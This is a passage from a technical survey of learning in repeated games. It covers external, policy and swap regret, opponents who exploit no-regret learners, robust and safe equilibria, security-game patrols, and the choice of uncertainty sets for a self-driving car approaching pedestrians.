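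A low learning rate makes the agent slow to leave its uniform starting point, and a high one makes it overreact to single moves. The bound is smallest at $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln K/T}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2T\ln K}$. With three actions and 10,000 rounds, the learning rate is about 0.015 and the regret is at most 148, or about 0.015 per round. If the agent doesn't know how long the match will last, it can lower the learning rate as it plays.

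Low regret also secures the game value on average, as it does in self-play. The agent's maximin strategy would have earned at least $VT$ against the same moves, and some single action would have done at least as well, so the agent earned at least $VT-148$. The same argument gives the security level in a general-sum game. The agent doesn't need to compute an equilibrium or know $V$. The guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the algorithm and its current probabilities, as long as it can't see the drawn action before it moves.

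The agent also exploits an opponent's steady habits. Against the opponent who plays rock half the time, it plays paper about 70% of the time after 300 rounds and 98% after 1,000. Over 10,000 rounds, it finishes only about 75 points behind an agent that always plays paper, which scores a net 2,500 on average.

Safe Policy Selection has a tighter limit on losses, about 7.5 over 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors compared with 47 for multiplicative weights, but it requires the game value and the worst case of every strategy it considers. Multiplicative weights needs only the payoffs in step 3. If the agent sees only its own payoff, it has to estimate what the other actions would have earned. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, quote a bound for one such algorithm, EXP3, that comes to about 0.096 a round in the three-action example.

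An opponent who knows the algorithm can win some of what the bound allows. In *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026), Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis describe a penalty kicker who profits by alternating her play against a goalkeeper who learns this way. In matching pennies, the opponent can alternate heads and tails, so that after each heads, the agent plays heads slightly more often than tails just as the opponent switches to tails. Over 10,000 rounds, with the best learning rate for two actions, the opponent wins about 59 on average, half of the 118 that the bound allows. Random errors in the agent's records don't necessarily help the agent, since the opponent can often still gain an amount proportional to $\sqrt T$.

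That loss is small compared with the nearly 1 per round that an agent can lose by always playing a best response to past frequencies.

### What the benchmark leaves out

External regret compares the agent's payoff with what a single action, played throughout, would have earned against the moves the opponent actually made. But if the agent had played that action throughout, the opponent might have moved differently.

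In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent might stay silent in the first round and then copy the agent's previous choice. Against this opponent, an agent that always confesses goes free once and then serves eight years in every later round. Its external regret is zero, because confessing was the better reply to every move the opponent made. An agent that always stays silent serves only one year a round, but has a regret of 1 a round, because confessing against a silent opponent would have set it free. Any algorithm with low external regret must confess in nearly every round, so it serves about eight years a round against this opponent.

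Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can even lower its regret by provoking the opponent into moves against which every action does badly. They propose *policy regret* instead. Let $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the agent's payoff in round $t$ after it has played those actions, with the opponent's reactions included. The two measures are

$$\text{external: }\max_a\sum_{t=1}^T\big[u_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a)-u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\big],$$

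$$\text{policy: }\max_a\sum_{t=1}^T\big[u_t(a,\dots,a)-u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\big].$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent that always confesses has a policy regret of almost 7 per round, and the one that always stays silent has almost none.

No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Suppose the agent opens with a particular action with probability $p$. If it does, the opponent makes it lose 1 in every later round, whatever it plays. Otherwise, it loses nothing. Over $T$ rounds, the agent loses about $pT$ on average, while it would have lost nothing by always playing a different action. With three actions, at least one has a probability of 1/3 or more of being the opening, so such an opponent can make the agent lose at least about a third of a point per round on average. The agent's external regret is still zero, because its actions after the first round don't affect its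 losses.

Learning becomes possible if the opponent forgets. Suppose its behaviour depends only on the agent's last $m$ actions. The agent can then divide the match into blocks of $\tau$ rounds, repeat one action throughout each block, and give an ordinary learning algorithm the block's average payoff as if it were a single round. After the first $m$ rounds of a block, the opponent is reacting only to the action that the agent is repeating. If the ordinary algorithm has a regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, and payoffs range from 0 to 1, Arora and colleagues' bound on policy regret is

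$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{mT}{\tau}+\tau .$$

Against the copying opponent, blocks of eight rounds are long enough to show that staying silent leads to less prison time. A silent block brings an average of 1 year a round if it follows another silent block, and 2.1 years if it follows a block of confessions. A block of confessions brings an average of 7 or 8 years a round.

The bound on regret per round falls slowly, though. With EXP3 and suitable block lengths, total policy regret over $T$ rounds grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$. For three actions and an opponent who remembers one round, the bound is about 0.26 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.057 after a million. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) applies the same idea to games with several moves and hidden information, where the opponent reacts to the agent's last few strategies.

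Repeating an action is also dangerous in a zero-sum game. If a rock-paper-scissors opponent always plays whatever beats the agent's last throw, an agent that repeats each throw eight times loses at least seven of every eight rounds. Its policy regret is still low, because repeating any single action would also have lost nearly every round. Playing uniformly at random would have averaged 0, but the benchmark includes only single actions. The agent can fix this by adding its maximin strategy to its options and drawing a new random action from that strategy in every round of a block.

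### Opponents that know the learning rule

An agent's regret limits what the opponent can win in a zero-sum game but not in a general-sum game, where the opponent's gain need not come from the agent's loss.

A useful reference point is the opponent's *Stackelberg value*, the most it could earn by announcing a strategy and letting the agent play a best response. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that, under mild conditions, an opponent can get nearly this much against any agent with low external regret. In some games it can get far more. Here is a version of their example, with the agent's payoff first in each cell:

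| | Opponent plays top | Opponent plays bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Middle | −1, −2 | 1, −2 |
| Right | 0, −2 | 0, 2 |

The opponent wants to play bottom while the agent plays right. If the opponent announces that it will play bottom more than half the time, the agent replies with middle and the opponent gets −2. If it announces bottom half the time or less, it can't average more than 0, so its Stackelberg value is 0.

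Suppose the agent always plays the action with the highest total so far, which multiplicative weights does approximately. The opponent plays top for 5,000 rounds, and the agent settles on left, which builds up a total of 500. The opponent then switches to bottom. After 500 more rounds, the total for left has fallen to 0 and the agent moves to right. Middle would now be the better reply, but its total is still far below zero because of its losses in the first half. The opponent collects 2 per round for the last 4,500 rounds and averages 0.9 per round over the whole match.

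The agent finishes with 0, and playing any single action in every round would not have done better. Its mistake shows up only when the rounds are grouped by the action it played. In the 4,500 rounds when it played "right", playing "middle" instead would have earned 4,500 more in total.

*Swap regret* measures this. It is the most the agent could have gained by a rule of the form "whenever I played $a$, play $\phi(a)$ instead":

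$$\max_\phi\sum_{t=1}^T\big[u(\phi(a_t),b_t)-u(a_t,b_t)\big],$$

where $b_t$ is the opponent's move. Deng and colleagues proved that an opponent can't average noticeably more than its Stackelberg value against an agent with low swap regret. Take all the rounds in which the agent played some action, and look at the opponent's mix of moves in them. If swap regret is low, the action was close to a best response to that mix. The opponent therefore did about as well as it would have by announcing the mix, and by definition that is no more than the Stackelberg value.

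Blum and Mansour showed how to build an agent with low swap regret from ordinary learners. The agent runs one copy of multiplicative weights for each action, and each copy recommends what to play in place of its action. The agent then chooses its action probabilities so that replacing every action as its copy recommends leaves them unchanged. Each copy learns from payoffs scaled by the probability that the agent played that copy's action. The agent's swap regret is at most the sum of the copies' regrets. With three actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 445, or 0.044 a round, which is three times the bound for external regret.

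The extra work of minimizing swap regret is unnecessary in zero-sum games, and also when the agent has only two actions, since low external regret then implies low swap regret. For other games, *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that protecting the agent may take a long time, because the opponent's payoff can fall very slowly towards the Stackelberg value, and that games with private information or several moves need stronger conditions.

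Low swap regret does not automatically protect a group of learners from manipulation. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers independent sellers on a marketplace whose owner tries to profit from their pricing algorithms. Even if every seller has low swap regret, the owner may gain by changing its behaviour over time. The sellers can prevent this with coordinated algorithms, but these have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, and the paper gives strong evidence that no fast method of doing so exists for games in general.

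The difficulty of finding the best manipulation gives an agent only weak protection. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always come close to the best possible sequence of moves against learners such as multiplicative weights in large general-sum games. But an opponent can profit without finding that sequence, as in the three-action game, where one switch halfway through was enough.

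### Choosing a learning algorithm

Low swap regret is not always best for the agent, because sometimes both sides gain when the agent uses an algorithm that the opponent can manipulate.

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) compares learning algorithms across all possible opponent payoffs. The opponent knows the agent's algorithm and plays the sequence of actions that maximizes its own long-run payoff against it. One algorithm *Pareto-dominates* another if it earns the agent at least as much per round in the long run for every possible opponent payoff function, and strictly more for some. An algorithm is *Pareto-optimal* if no other algorithm dominates it.

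One way to compare algorithms is by their *menus*. An algorithm's menu is the set of average outcomes that an opponent can bring about, where an outcome gives the share of rounds in which each pair of actions occurs. In the three-action game, the manipulated agent's menu includes an outcome that a low-swap-regret agent's menu doesn't: 50% left against top, 5% left against bottom and 45% right against bottom.

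Except in degenerate games, all algorithms with low swap regret have the same menu, and every low-regret algorithm's menu contains it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that low-swap-regret algorithms are Pareto-optimal, whereas in some games another algorithm dominates multiplicative weights. All low-regret algorithms have the same worst-case payoff, the agent's security level, so their differences matter only against opponents who aren't trying to harm the agent. There are infinitely many Pareto-optimal algorithms, and an agent that knows nothing about the opponent's payoffs has no clear reason to prefer any one of them.

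If the agent does know something about them, it can choose better. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider suppose that it has a prior over $k$ types, each with its own payoffs. A linear programme then finds the best low-regret algorithm. It assigns one average outcome to each type and maximises the agent's expected payoff under three constraints:

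- every outcome leaves the agent with no external regret;
- no type prefers another type's outcome to its own;
- every type gets at least its Stackelberg value.

The agent and opponent then follow a schedule of moves that produces the assigned outcome. If the opponent departs from the schedule, the agent switches to a low-swap-regret algorithm for the rest of the match.

The three-action game shows what this can achieve when the agent knows the opponent's payoffs. In this game, a low-swap-regret agent earns at most 0.1 a round, when the opponent always plays top. Under the best schedule, the agent plays left against top in 5/16 of rounds, middle against bottom in 11/32 and right against bottom in 11/32. The agent averages 0.375 and the opponent averages 0, which is as much as the opponent could get by departing from the schedule. A schedule slightly more generous to the opponent would give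 it a reason to comply. The agent deliberately plays right against bottom, although middle would earn it more, to make up for the rounds in which the opponent accepts −2.

Requiring low regret can itself reduce the agent's payoff, for instance by ruling out lasting silence in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without this requirement, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues can get within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible algorithm, but the computing time grows exponentially with either the size of the game or the number of types, whichever is smaller. If the goal is only to maximize the payoff against the worst type, an efficient algorithm exists. All these results assume a patient opponent who knows the agent's algorithm, and payoffs averaged over a very long match.

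### Steering an opponent that learns

The agent can also steer the opponent. In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) study opponents whose behaviour depends only on how often the agent played each action in the last $m$ rounds. The agent doesn't know the opponent's rule, but it has a list of $N$ candidates that includes the right one.

For each of the $N$ candidates, the agent prepares a sequence of $2m$ rounds, where $m$ is the number of rounds the opponent remembers. The first half fills the opponent's memory with a misleading record, and the second half exploits it. The agent then treats the sequences like slot machines with unknown payouts, trying them all and favouring those that have earned the most. With payoffs between 0 and 1, over a match of $T$ rounds it earns at least half of the best possible total, less an amount proportional to $\sqrt{NmT}+m$.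 The guarantee is half because the agent counts on profiting only in the second half of each sequence. For ten candidates, a memory of five rounds and a match of 10,000 rounds, the square root is about 700.

The proof also needs a "blank" action that gives both players a payoff of 0 whatever the other player does, so that the agent can clear the opponent's memory between trials, but few real games have such an action.

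Ahmadi and colleagues also measured how much a player gains by deception over the best fixed strategy, in random games against an opponent who always plays a best response to past frequencies. The gain was substantial in zero-sum games and consistently small in general-sum games, perhaps because the players there could often find an outcome that suited both.

An agent may have advice from a machine-learning system, such as a prediction of the opponent's payoffs. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) study how much such advice helps when the opponent is a low-regret learner. The agent aims for its Stackelberg value by playing steadily while the opponent learns to respond. Against some learners, finding the right strategy without advice takes a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the agent's number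 of actions. A simulator of the opponent can reduce this to a polynomial number, provided that the simulator itself has low regret and the strategy it suggests earns within $\delta$ of the Stackelberg value. The agent then gets within $\delta+\varepsilon$ of that value.

Advice that may be wrong is much less useful. Ideally, the agent would come close to its Stackelberg value when the advice is accurate and have low regret when it isn't. It can do both in games with two actions per player, if the opponent has low regret over every sufficiently long stretch of play. Suppose the advice is to play the first action 70% of the time. The agent can try 65% for a while and then 75%. If the opponent settles on a different reply to each, the strategy the agent wants lies between the two, and the advice was about right.

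This fails in larger games. Handina and colleagues constructed a game in which no algorithm can meet both goals against every low-regret opponent, even if the opponent has low swap regret. The opponent can steer a cautious agent away from the actions that would confirm the advice. Checking the advice can also take about as many rounds as finding the strategy without the advice.

They do offer a weaker guarantee for an agent that knows how low the opponent keeps its regret and over which stretches of play. The agent then gets at least its payoff in some approximate *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by switching to one fixed action. With good advice, it sometimes gets more. But a game can have many such equilibria, and the guarantee may refer to one that gives the agent a low payoff.

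### Three demands on a learner

Rob Powers and Yoav Shoham proposed a broader test in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2004). The designer names a target class of opponents, and the algorithm must then meet three demands, each within a small margin and with high probability after a reasonable number of rounds:

- *Targeted optimality*: against any opponent in the class, it earns as much on average as a best response to that opponent.
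- *Compatibility*: against a copy of itself, it earns as much as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.
- *Safety*: against everyone else, it earns at least its security level.

Multiplicative weights meets the safety requirement and does nearly as well as a best response against any opponent with a fixed strategy. However, it does about as badly as possible against the copying opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When two copies play each other in a zero-sum game, their average play approaches an equilibrium, but in other games low regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium.

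Powers and Shoham's algorithm met all three demands when the target class was opponents with fixed strategies. In 2005 they extended the class to opponents with limited memory, including the one that copies. In 2010 Doran Chakraborty and Peter Stone published another algorithm for opponents with limited memory, which is safe and converges to a Nash equilibrium in self-play.

The class can't include every opponent, because one who punishes a single wrong opening move for the rest of the match defeats any learner, just as it rules out low policy regret. Opponents with long memories are also a problem. The number of histories they might react to grows exponentially with the length of their memory, and the agent may have to see many of these histories before it knows what to play.

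The safety guarantee here is also weaker than in methods that track gifts, because Powers and Shoham apply it only to the average payoff after many rounds. An agent that loses 1 per round for 100 rounds while it explores is behind by an average of only 0.01 per round after 10,000 rounds, but by 1 per round if the match stops at 100.

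## When payoffs, surroundings or rationality are uncertain too

The penalty kicker's guarantee of 6/7, or about 86%, assumes that she scores exactly half the time when she shoots left and the keeper dives left. If her true chance is 0.3, she scores only 80% of the time with the same mixture against a keeper who always dives left. An agent can also be wrong about how its surroundings will respond to its actions, or about how rational its opponent is. Several kinds of equilibrium allow for such mistakes, but many of them still rely on the opponent playing its equilibrium strategy.

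### Uncertain payoffs

In 2006 Aghassi and Bertsimas proposed the *robust-optimisation equilibrium* for players who know only a range of possible payoffs. Each player $i$ has a set $U_i$ of payoff tables that it considers possible, with no probabilities attached. Given the others' strategies $x_{-i}$, it chooses the strategy with the best worst case over that set:

$$x_i\in\arg\max_{x}\;\min_{A\in U_i}u_i(x,x_{-i};A).$$

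The strategies form an equilibrium if each player's strategy maximizes their worst-case payoff, given the others' strategies. The worst case here covers only the uncertain payoffs, whereas under maximin it covers everything the opponent might do. Each player still expects the others to keep to their equilibrium strategies.

At least one such equilibrium exists in every finite game if the sets are closed and bounded. For any single payoff table, a player's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities. The minimum of linear functions is concave, which is enough for a fixed-point argument like Nash's.

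Suppose the kicker and the keeper know only that her chance of scoring when both go left is between 0.3 and 0.7. Each plans for the worst case, which is 0.3 for her and 0.7 for him. If she shoots left with probability $p$, he is willing to randomise only if both dives seem equally good to him, so $1-0.3p=0.8+0.2p$ and $p=0.4$. If he dives left with probability $q$, she is willing to randomise only if both shots seem equally good to her, so $1-0.7q=0.8+0.2q$ and $q=2/9$. When the chance was known to be 0.5, both probabilities were 2/7.

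At equilibrium, the kicker now scores 84% of the time in her own worst case. But if the keeper always dives left, her equilibrium strategy could score as little as 72% of the time. She could guarantee 84% whatever he does by shooting left with probability 2/9 instead. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy would normally give her that guarantee. It doesn't here because uncertainty about payoffs makes the two players plan for different payoff tables. Her worst-case gain therefore no longer equals his worst-case loss, so the game is in effect general-sum.

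Crespi, Radi and Rocca's *Robust games* (2017) proved that, for a fairly general class of games, these equilibria are also approximate Nash equilibria of the game without uncertainty. If the true chance in the example is 0.5, the kicker could gain at most 0.03 by changing her strategy and the keeper at most 0.06. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (2020) measures uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1 and defines the "opportunity cost of uncertainty" as the extra profit a player would make if uncertainty were lower.

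### Uncertain surroundings

In each state of a *Markov game*, the players act at the same time, collect rewards and move to a new state with probabilities that depend on all their actions. An agent trained in a simulator knows these probabilities only roughly. For example, a real car on a wet road may not brake as the simulated one did.

In a *robust Markov game*, each player therefore has an uncertainty set $\mathcal U_i$ around the estimated probabilities. Its *robust value* is its expected total reward under the worst probabilities in that set:

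$$V_i^{\pi}(s)=\min_{P\in\mathcal U_i}\mathbb E_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}r_{i,t}\,\Big|\,s_1=s\Big],$$

where $\pi$ stands for all the players' strategies and $H$ is the number of steps. At a *robust Nash equilibrium*, no player can raise its robust value by changing its strategy alone.

The usual uncertainty set lets the probabilities of the next state shift by at most ρ in *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities. Suppose the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. If ρ is 0.1, the worst case moves 10 percentage points from the good state to the bad one, and the expected value drops from 8 to 7. The player works backwards from the last step, assuming the worst such shift at each step.

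*Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) cites a proof that when rewards are uncertain, finding a robust Nash equilibrium is computationally hard even in two-player zero-sum games. Researchers usually aim instead for a *robust coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no player can raise its worst-case reward by deciding in advance to deviate from the joint strategy.

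Much of the recent theory is about *sample complexity*, the number of simulated moves an algorithm needs to come within ε of such an equilibrium. With ten players and five actions each, every state has $5^{10}$, or nearly 10 million, combinations of actions. In ordinary Markov games an algorithm doesn't need to try them all, because each player can treat the others as part of its surroundings and learn the average effect of its own five actions, using one sampled next state per trial.

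That shortcut fails for worst cases. Wang gives an example with two states, worth 0 and 1, and ρ = 0.5. One combination of actions always leads to the first state and has a worst case of 0. Another always leads to the second state and has a worst case of 0.5. If the two combinations are equally likely, the average worst case is 0.25. But a player that averages the probabilities first gets an even chance of either state, for which the worst case is 0. Estimating the worst case from a single sampled next state fails too. Whatever score the player gives each state, its average score for an even chance is halfway between its scores for the two certain cases. If those two scores are correct, the even chance scores 0.25 instead of 0.

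DR-NVI, an algorithm published earlier in 2024, avoids the problem by sampling every combination of actions, so its cost grows exponentially with the number of players. Three later methods avoid that growth:

- Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, changed the uncertainty set. They first average over the other players' actions and then allow a shift of up to ρ. They argue that this is closer to how people handle uncertainty about others.
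- Jiao and Li (2024), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning*, used a *contamination* set, in which an adversary picks the next state with a fixed probability and otherwise the estimated probabilities apply. The worst case of an average then equals the average of the worst cases, so the shortcut works again. For a fixed number of players, no method can need substantially fewer samples.
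- Wang kept the usual set but drew a batch of next states for each combination of actions that came up in simulated play. With $n$ states in the batch, the average error in the worst-case estimate is at most the range of the state values divided by $2\sqrt n$, however many states the game has. All players learn from the same batch.

The formulas below leave out constants and logarithms. $S$ is the number of states, $A_i$ is the number of actions player $i$ has, $A_*$ is the largest $A_i$, and $D$ is the smaller of $H$ and 1/ρ (or 1 over the contamination probability). The last column is for ten players with five actions each, ten steps, ρ = 0.1 and an error of 0.5 in a total reward of up to 10.

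| Method | Samples needed | Example, per state |
|---|---|---|
| DR-NVI | $SH^3D\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 390 billion |
| Shi and colleagues | $SH^6D\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^4$ | 8 billion |
| Jiao and Li | $SH^3D\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 2 million |
| Wang | $SA_*H^5D^4/\varepsilon^4$ | 80 billion |

These are upper limits, and an algorithm may need far fewer samples in practice. They also can't be used to rank the methods, because the sets protect against different things. Only DR-NVI and Wang's method solve the same problem, and in this example Wang's has the lower limit only with ten or more players. With three players, the limits are 5 million samples for DR-NVI and 80 billion for Wang's. Jiao and Li describe an earlier way of avoiding the exponential growth, which needed the fewest samples when the uncertainty level was at most $\varepsilon/(SH^2)$. With 100 states, that level would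 be 0.00005 here, too small to protect against much.

For games with very large numbers of states, Gai and Shi (2026), in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, describe each state and action by $d$ numerical features and assume that the transition probabilities are linear in them. The number of samples needed then depends on $d$ rather than the number of states, but it still grows with $H^9$.

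Often there is no simulator, only a record of past play. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) study this case for two-player zero-sum games in *Sample-Efficient Tabular Self-Play for Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning*. The amount of data their method needs grows with the sum of the two players' numbers of actions, whereas an earlier method's grew with the product. It also depends on how well the record covers what would happen if one player left the equilibrium. They also proved a lower limit on the data any method needs. Once the uncertainty level is above roughly $1/H$, where $H$ is the number of steps in the game, doubling it halves that limit. This is because an adversary that can often send the player to the worst state makes all other states more alike, so the player has less to learn about the distant future.

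Robust Markov games protect each player from errors about the surroundings, but like the kicker's equilibrium, they assume that the other players follow the solution, which is a weakness for an agent facing strangers. Shi and colleagues' set gives some protection when the others deviate. If they shift their joint play by no more than ρ, the averaged transition probabilities also shift by no more than ρ and stay in the set. The set doesn't cover the effect of the changed play on immediate rewards.

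### Uncertain rationality

People make mistakes, but they make costly ones less often. *Quantal response* turns this into a formula. In its most common form, a player chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\Pr(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\lambda u(b)}},$$

where $u(a)$ is the action's expected payoff and λ measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. At λ = 0 the player chooses uniformly at random, and as λ grows it approaches a best response. With two actions and λ = 1, the player picks the worse one 27% of the time if it costs 1 and only 5% of the time if it costs 3. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, every player responds in this way to the others' error-prone strategies. It is a prediction about behaviour, and, as Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*,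 it gives no protection if the others behave differently.

Ganzfried's safe equilibrium makes a blunter assumption. The opponent does whatever is worst for the agent with probability ε and plays a best response otherwise. If $x$ is the agent's strategy, the opponent's strategy is

$$y=\varepsilon\,\tau+(1-\varepsilon)\,\rho,$$

where τ minimises the agent's payoff against $x$ and ρ maximises the opponent's own. At a safe equilibrium, $x$ is in turn a best response to $y$. (The agent can also allow for the opponent having similar doubts about it.)

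In Chicken, where a crash has a payoff of −10, going straight has an expected payoff of $1-11s$ if the other driver goes straight with probability $s$, and swerving has an expected payoff of $-s$, so swerving is better whenever $s$ is above 0.1. The worst-case part of the opponent always goes straight, so the agent should always swerve if ε is above 0.1. If a crash had a payoff of −10,000, the threshold would be 0.0001. Safe equilibrium thus accounts for the size of the possible loss, which ordinary equilibrium failed to do in this game.

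Below the threshold, however, there are again several equilibria. With ε at 0.05, swerving 90% of the time is a safe equilibrium strategy for the agent, but so is always going straight, if the rational part of the opponent swerves. If the agent always goes straight, an opponent following a different equilibrium would crash into it.

Computing a safe equilibrium is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. Ganzfried's exact method took under a second on average for two players with 20 actions each, but almost eight minutes for three players with only five.

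Lanzetti and colleagues put the uncertainty around the equilibrium itself. At a *strategically robust equilibrium*, each player does as well as it can against the worst strategy close to the one it expects:

$$x_i\in\arg\max_x\;\min_{\sigma:\,W(\sigma,x_{-i})\le\varepsilon}u_i(x,\sigma).$$

The distance $W$ comes from *optimal transport*. It measures the least probability that must move between actions to turn one strategy into the other, weighted by how different the actions are, so a move to a similar action can count for less. If a shop expects its rival to charge $10, a price of $11 could count as a smaller surprise than a price of $20. When all actions are equally far apart, $W$ is the total variation distance. The set also includes strategies that use actions the opponent would never play at equilibrium, whereas a set based on Kullback–Leibler divergence would exclude them.

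At ε = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium, and at a large enough ε it is maximin play. It exists whenever a mixed Nash equilibrium is guaranteed to exist, and finding one is no harder in theory than finding a Nash equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games it changes nothing, since equilibrium and maximin strategies are already the same.

In other games it can make both sides better off, as in this game between an employee and an employer (the employee's payoff comes first):

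| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Shirk | 0, −5 | 10, −10 |
| Work | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

At the Nash equilibrium, the employee shirks half the time and the employer inspects half the time, giving them average payoffs of 5 and −2.5. Suppose each instead allows for the other's probability being up to 10 percentage points off. The employee is indifferent between working and shirking when the worst-case chance of inspection is 50%, so the expected chance is 40%. By the same reasoning, the employer expects shirking 40% of the time. If both behave as expected, their payoffs rise to 5.4 and −1.4. If the employee shirks or the employer inspects up to 10 percentage points more than expected, the other still gets at least its Nash payoff. Lanzetti and colleagues found similar gains in a traffic game and a game about contributing to a public good. But the gains depend on both sides planning this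 way, which an agent can't assume of a stranger.

### Patrols against an unknown attacker

In a *security game*, a defender has too few guards to cover every target and chooses how often to patrol each one. An attacker can watch for weeks and learn these probabilities, but not where the guards will be on a given day. The defender therefore commits to a mixed strategy first, and the standard solution assumes that the attacker then plays a best response. Ganzfried's three-target example, which lists the defender's payoff first, shows how risky that assumption can be.

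| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard 1 | 4, −3 | −1, 1 | −7, 2 |
| Guard 2 | −5, 5 | 2, −1 | −1, 4 |
| Guard 3 | −9, 1 | −1, 8 | 9, −4 |

Against a perfectly rational attacker, the defender's best commitment is to guard target 2 with probability 7/13 and target 3 with probability 6/13. The attacker then expects 3.15 from either target 1 or target 2, but the defender gets 0.62 if the attacker chooses target 2 and −6.85 if it chooses target 1. The defender can break the tie by guarding target 2 slightly less often, but then relies on the attacker noticing a tiny difference.

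A more robust method is to prepare for an attack on any target whose payoff to the attacker is within δ of the best available. For moderate values of δ, the best patrol here guards target 2 with probability $(7-\delta)/13$ and target 3 the rest of the time. Target 1 then gives the attacker δ less than its best target, and the defender gets $(8-3\delta)/13$ as long as the attacker avoids mistakes that large. Each unit increase in δ lowers the defender's payoff by about 0.23.

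The table compares this method with Ganzfried's strategies. The first column of results is for a rational attacker that breaks ties in the defender's favour, and the second is for a quantal attacker with λ = 1.

| Patrol | Rational attacker | Quantal attacker | Worst target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best commitment | 0.62 | −2.93 | −6.85 |
| Margin of 1 | 0.38 | −1.57 | −7.15 |
| Margin of 3 | −0.08 | −0.43 | −7.77 |
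| Nash equilibrium | 0.40 | −1.11 | −3.06 |
| Safe equilibrium, ε from 0.31 to 0.57 | 0.10 | −0.99 | −1.77 |
| Maximin | −0.96 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The patrol with a margin of 3 does best against the quantal attacker, but it leaves target 1 unguarded and relies on the attacker rarely choosing that target. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1, this patrol's payoff drops from −0.43 to −1.28, which is worse than maximin. The safe equilibrium strategy guards target 1 with probability 0.44, so it gains less against a predictable attacker but also loses less when the attacker is unpredictable. The Nash equilibrium strategy is also a safe equilibrium strategy when ε is below 0.31, as is the maximin strategy when ε is above 0.57.

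These figures are calculations for an invented game. Ganzfried's experiments measured the speed and accuracy of his algorithms, not their results against people. A real defender would need evidence about λ, or about how large attackers' mistakes tend to be, before choosing between these patrols.

### How large the uncertainty set should be

The simplest way to choose the size is to include everything the data haven't ruled out. Lanzetti and colleagues' main example shows how this could work. A self-driving car approaches a parent and child at the roadside. The car can maintain its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. In one Nash equilibrium, the car maintains its speed and the family waits. If the family crosses instead, the payoffs are −50 for the car and −100 for the family.

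| Radius ε | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | Car maintains speed, family waits; or car stops, family crosses |
| 0.03 to 0.11 | Car slows down, family waits; or car stops, family crosses |
| 0.11 to 0.65 | Car slows down, family waits |
| 0.66 and above | Car stops, family waits |

If the designers have watched three pedestrians in this situation and all of them waited, the 95% upper limit on the chance of crossing is 63%. After 25 pedestrians who all waited, it is 11%. Slowing down is the car's only equilibrium strategy between those two values, so a rough estimate is enough. Maintaining speed would be justified only after about 100 such observations, all of people like those the car will meet. Children near a school may behave differently from the commuters in the record.

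A set that is too large produces strategies like the one in the last row, where the car and the family both wait. The agent is then playing its maximin strategy, and enlarging the set further changes nothing. In a game with many steps, this can happen at a radius that looks small. An adversary that can choose the next state with probability 0.1 at every step has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten steps. The usual sets also let the worst case occur in every state at once, even when a single cause, such as a wet road, couldn't make all the estimates wrong in the worst direction.

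If average results stay below the calculated worst case over many rounds, the set is too small. One bad outcome proves little, because the calculation concerns an average. Where a single failure could be a collision, the designers can't wait for many rounds of evidence, but they can recompute the strategy for several set sizes before deployment, as in the table. If a slightly larger set changes the strategy, as it does for the car at 0.03, they should compare what each strategy would lose if the size were wrong. Slowing down gives the car a higher average payoff than maintaining its speed when more than 3% of pedestrians cross, and only a slightly lower one when nobody crosses.

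## Keeping physical systems safe around agents they cannot predict

A penalty kicker can accept missing one shot in seven, but a self-driving car can't hit even one pedestrian in a thousand. A mixed strategy wouldn't help the car, because it protects only the average over many encounters, and the car has to get through each one safely. Designers of cars, aircraft and robots therefore want a stronger guarantee that no move the other side is able to make will lead to a crash. Such a guarantee is possible only because physical opponents have limits on how fast they can move, turn and brake.

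### Finding the states that are already lost

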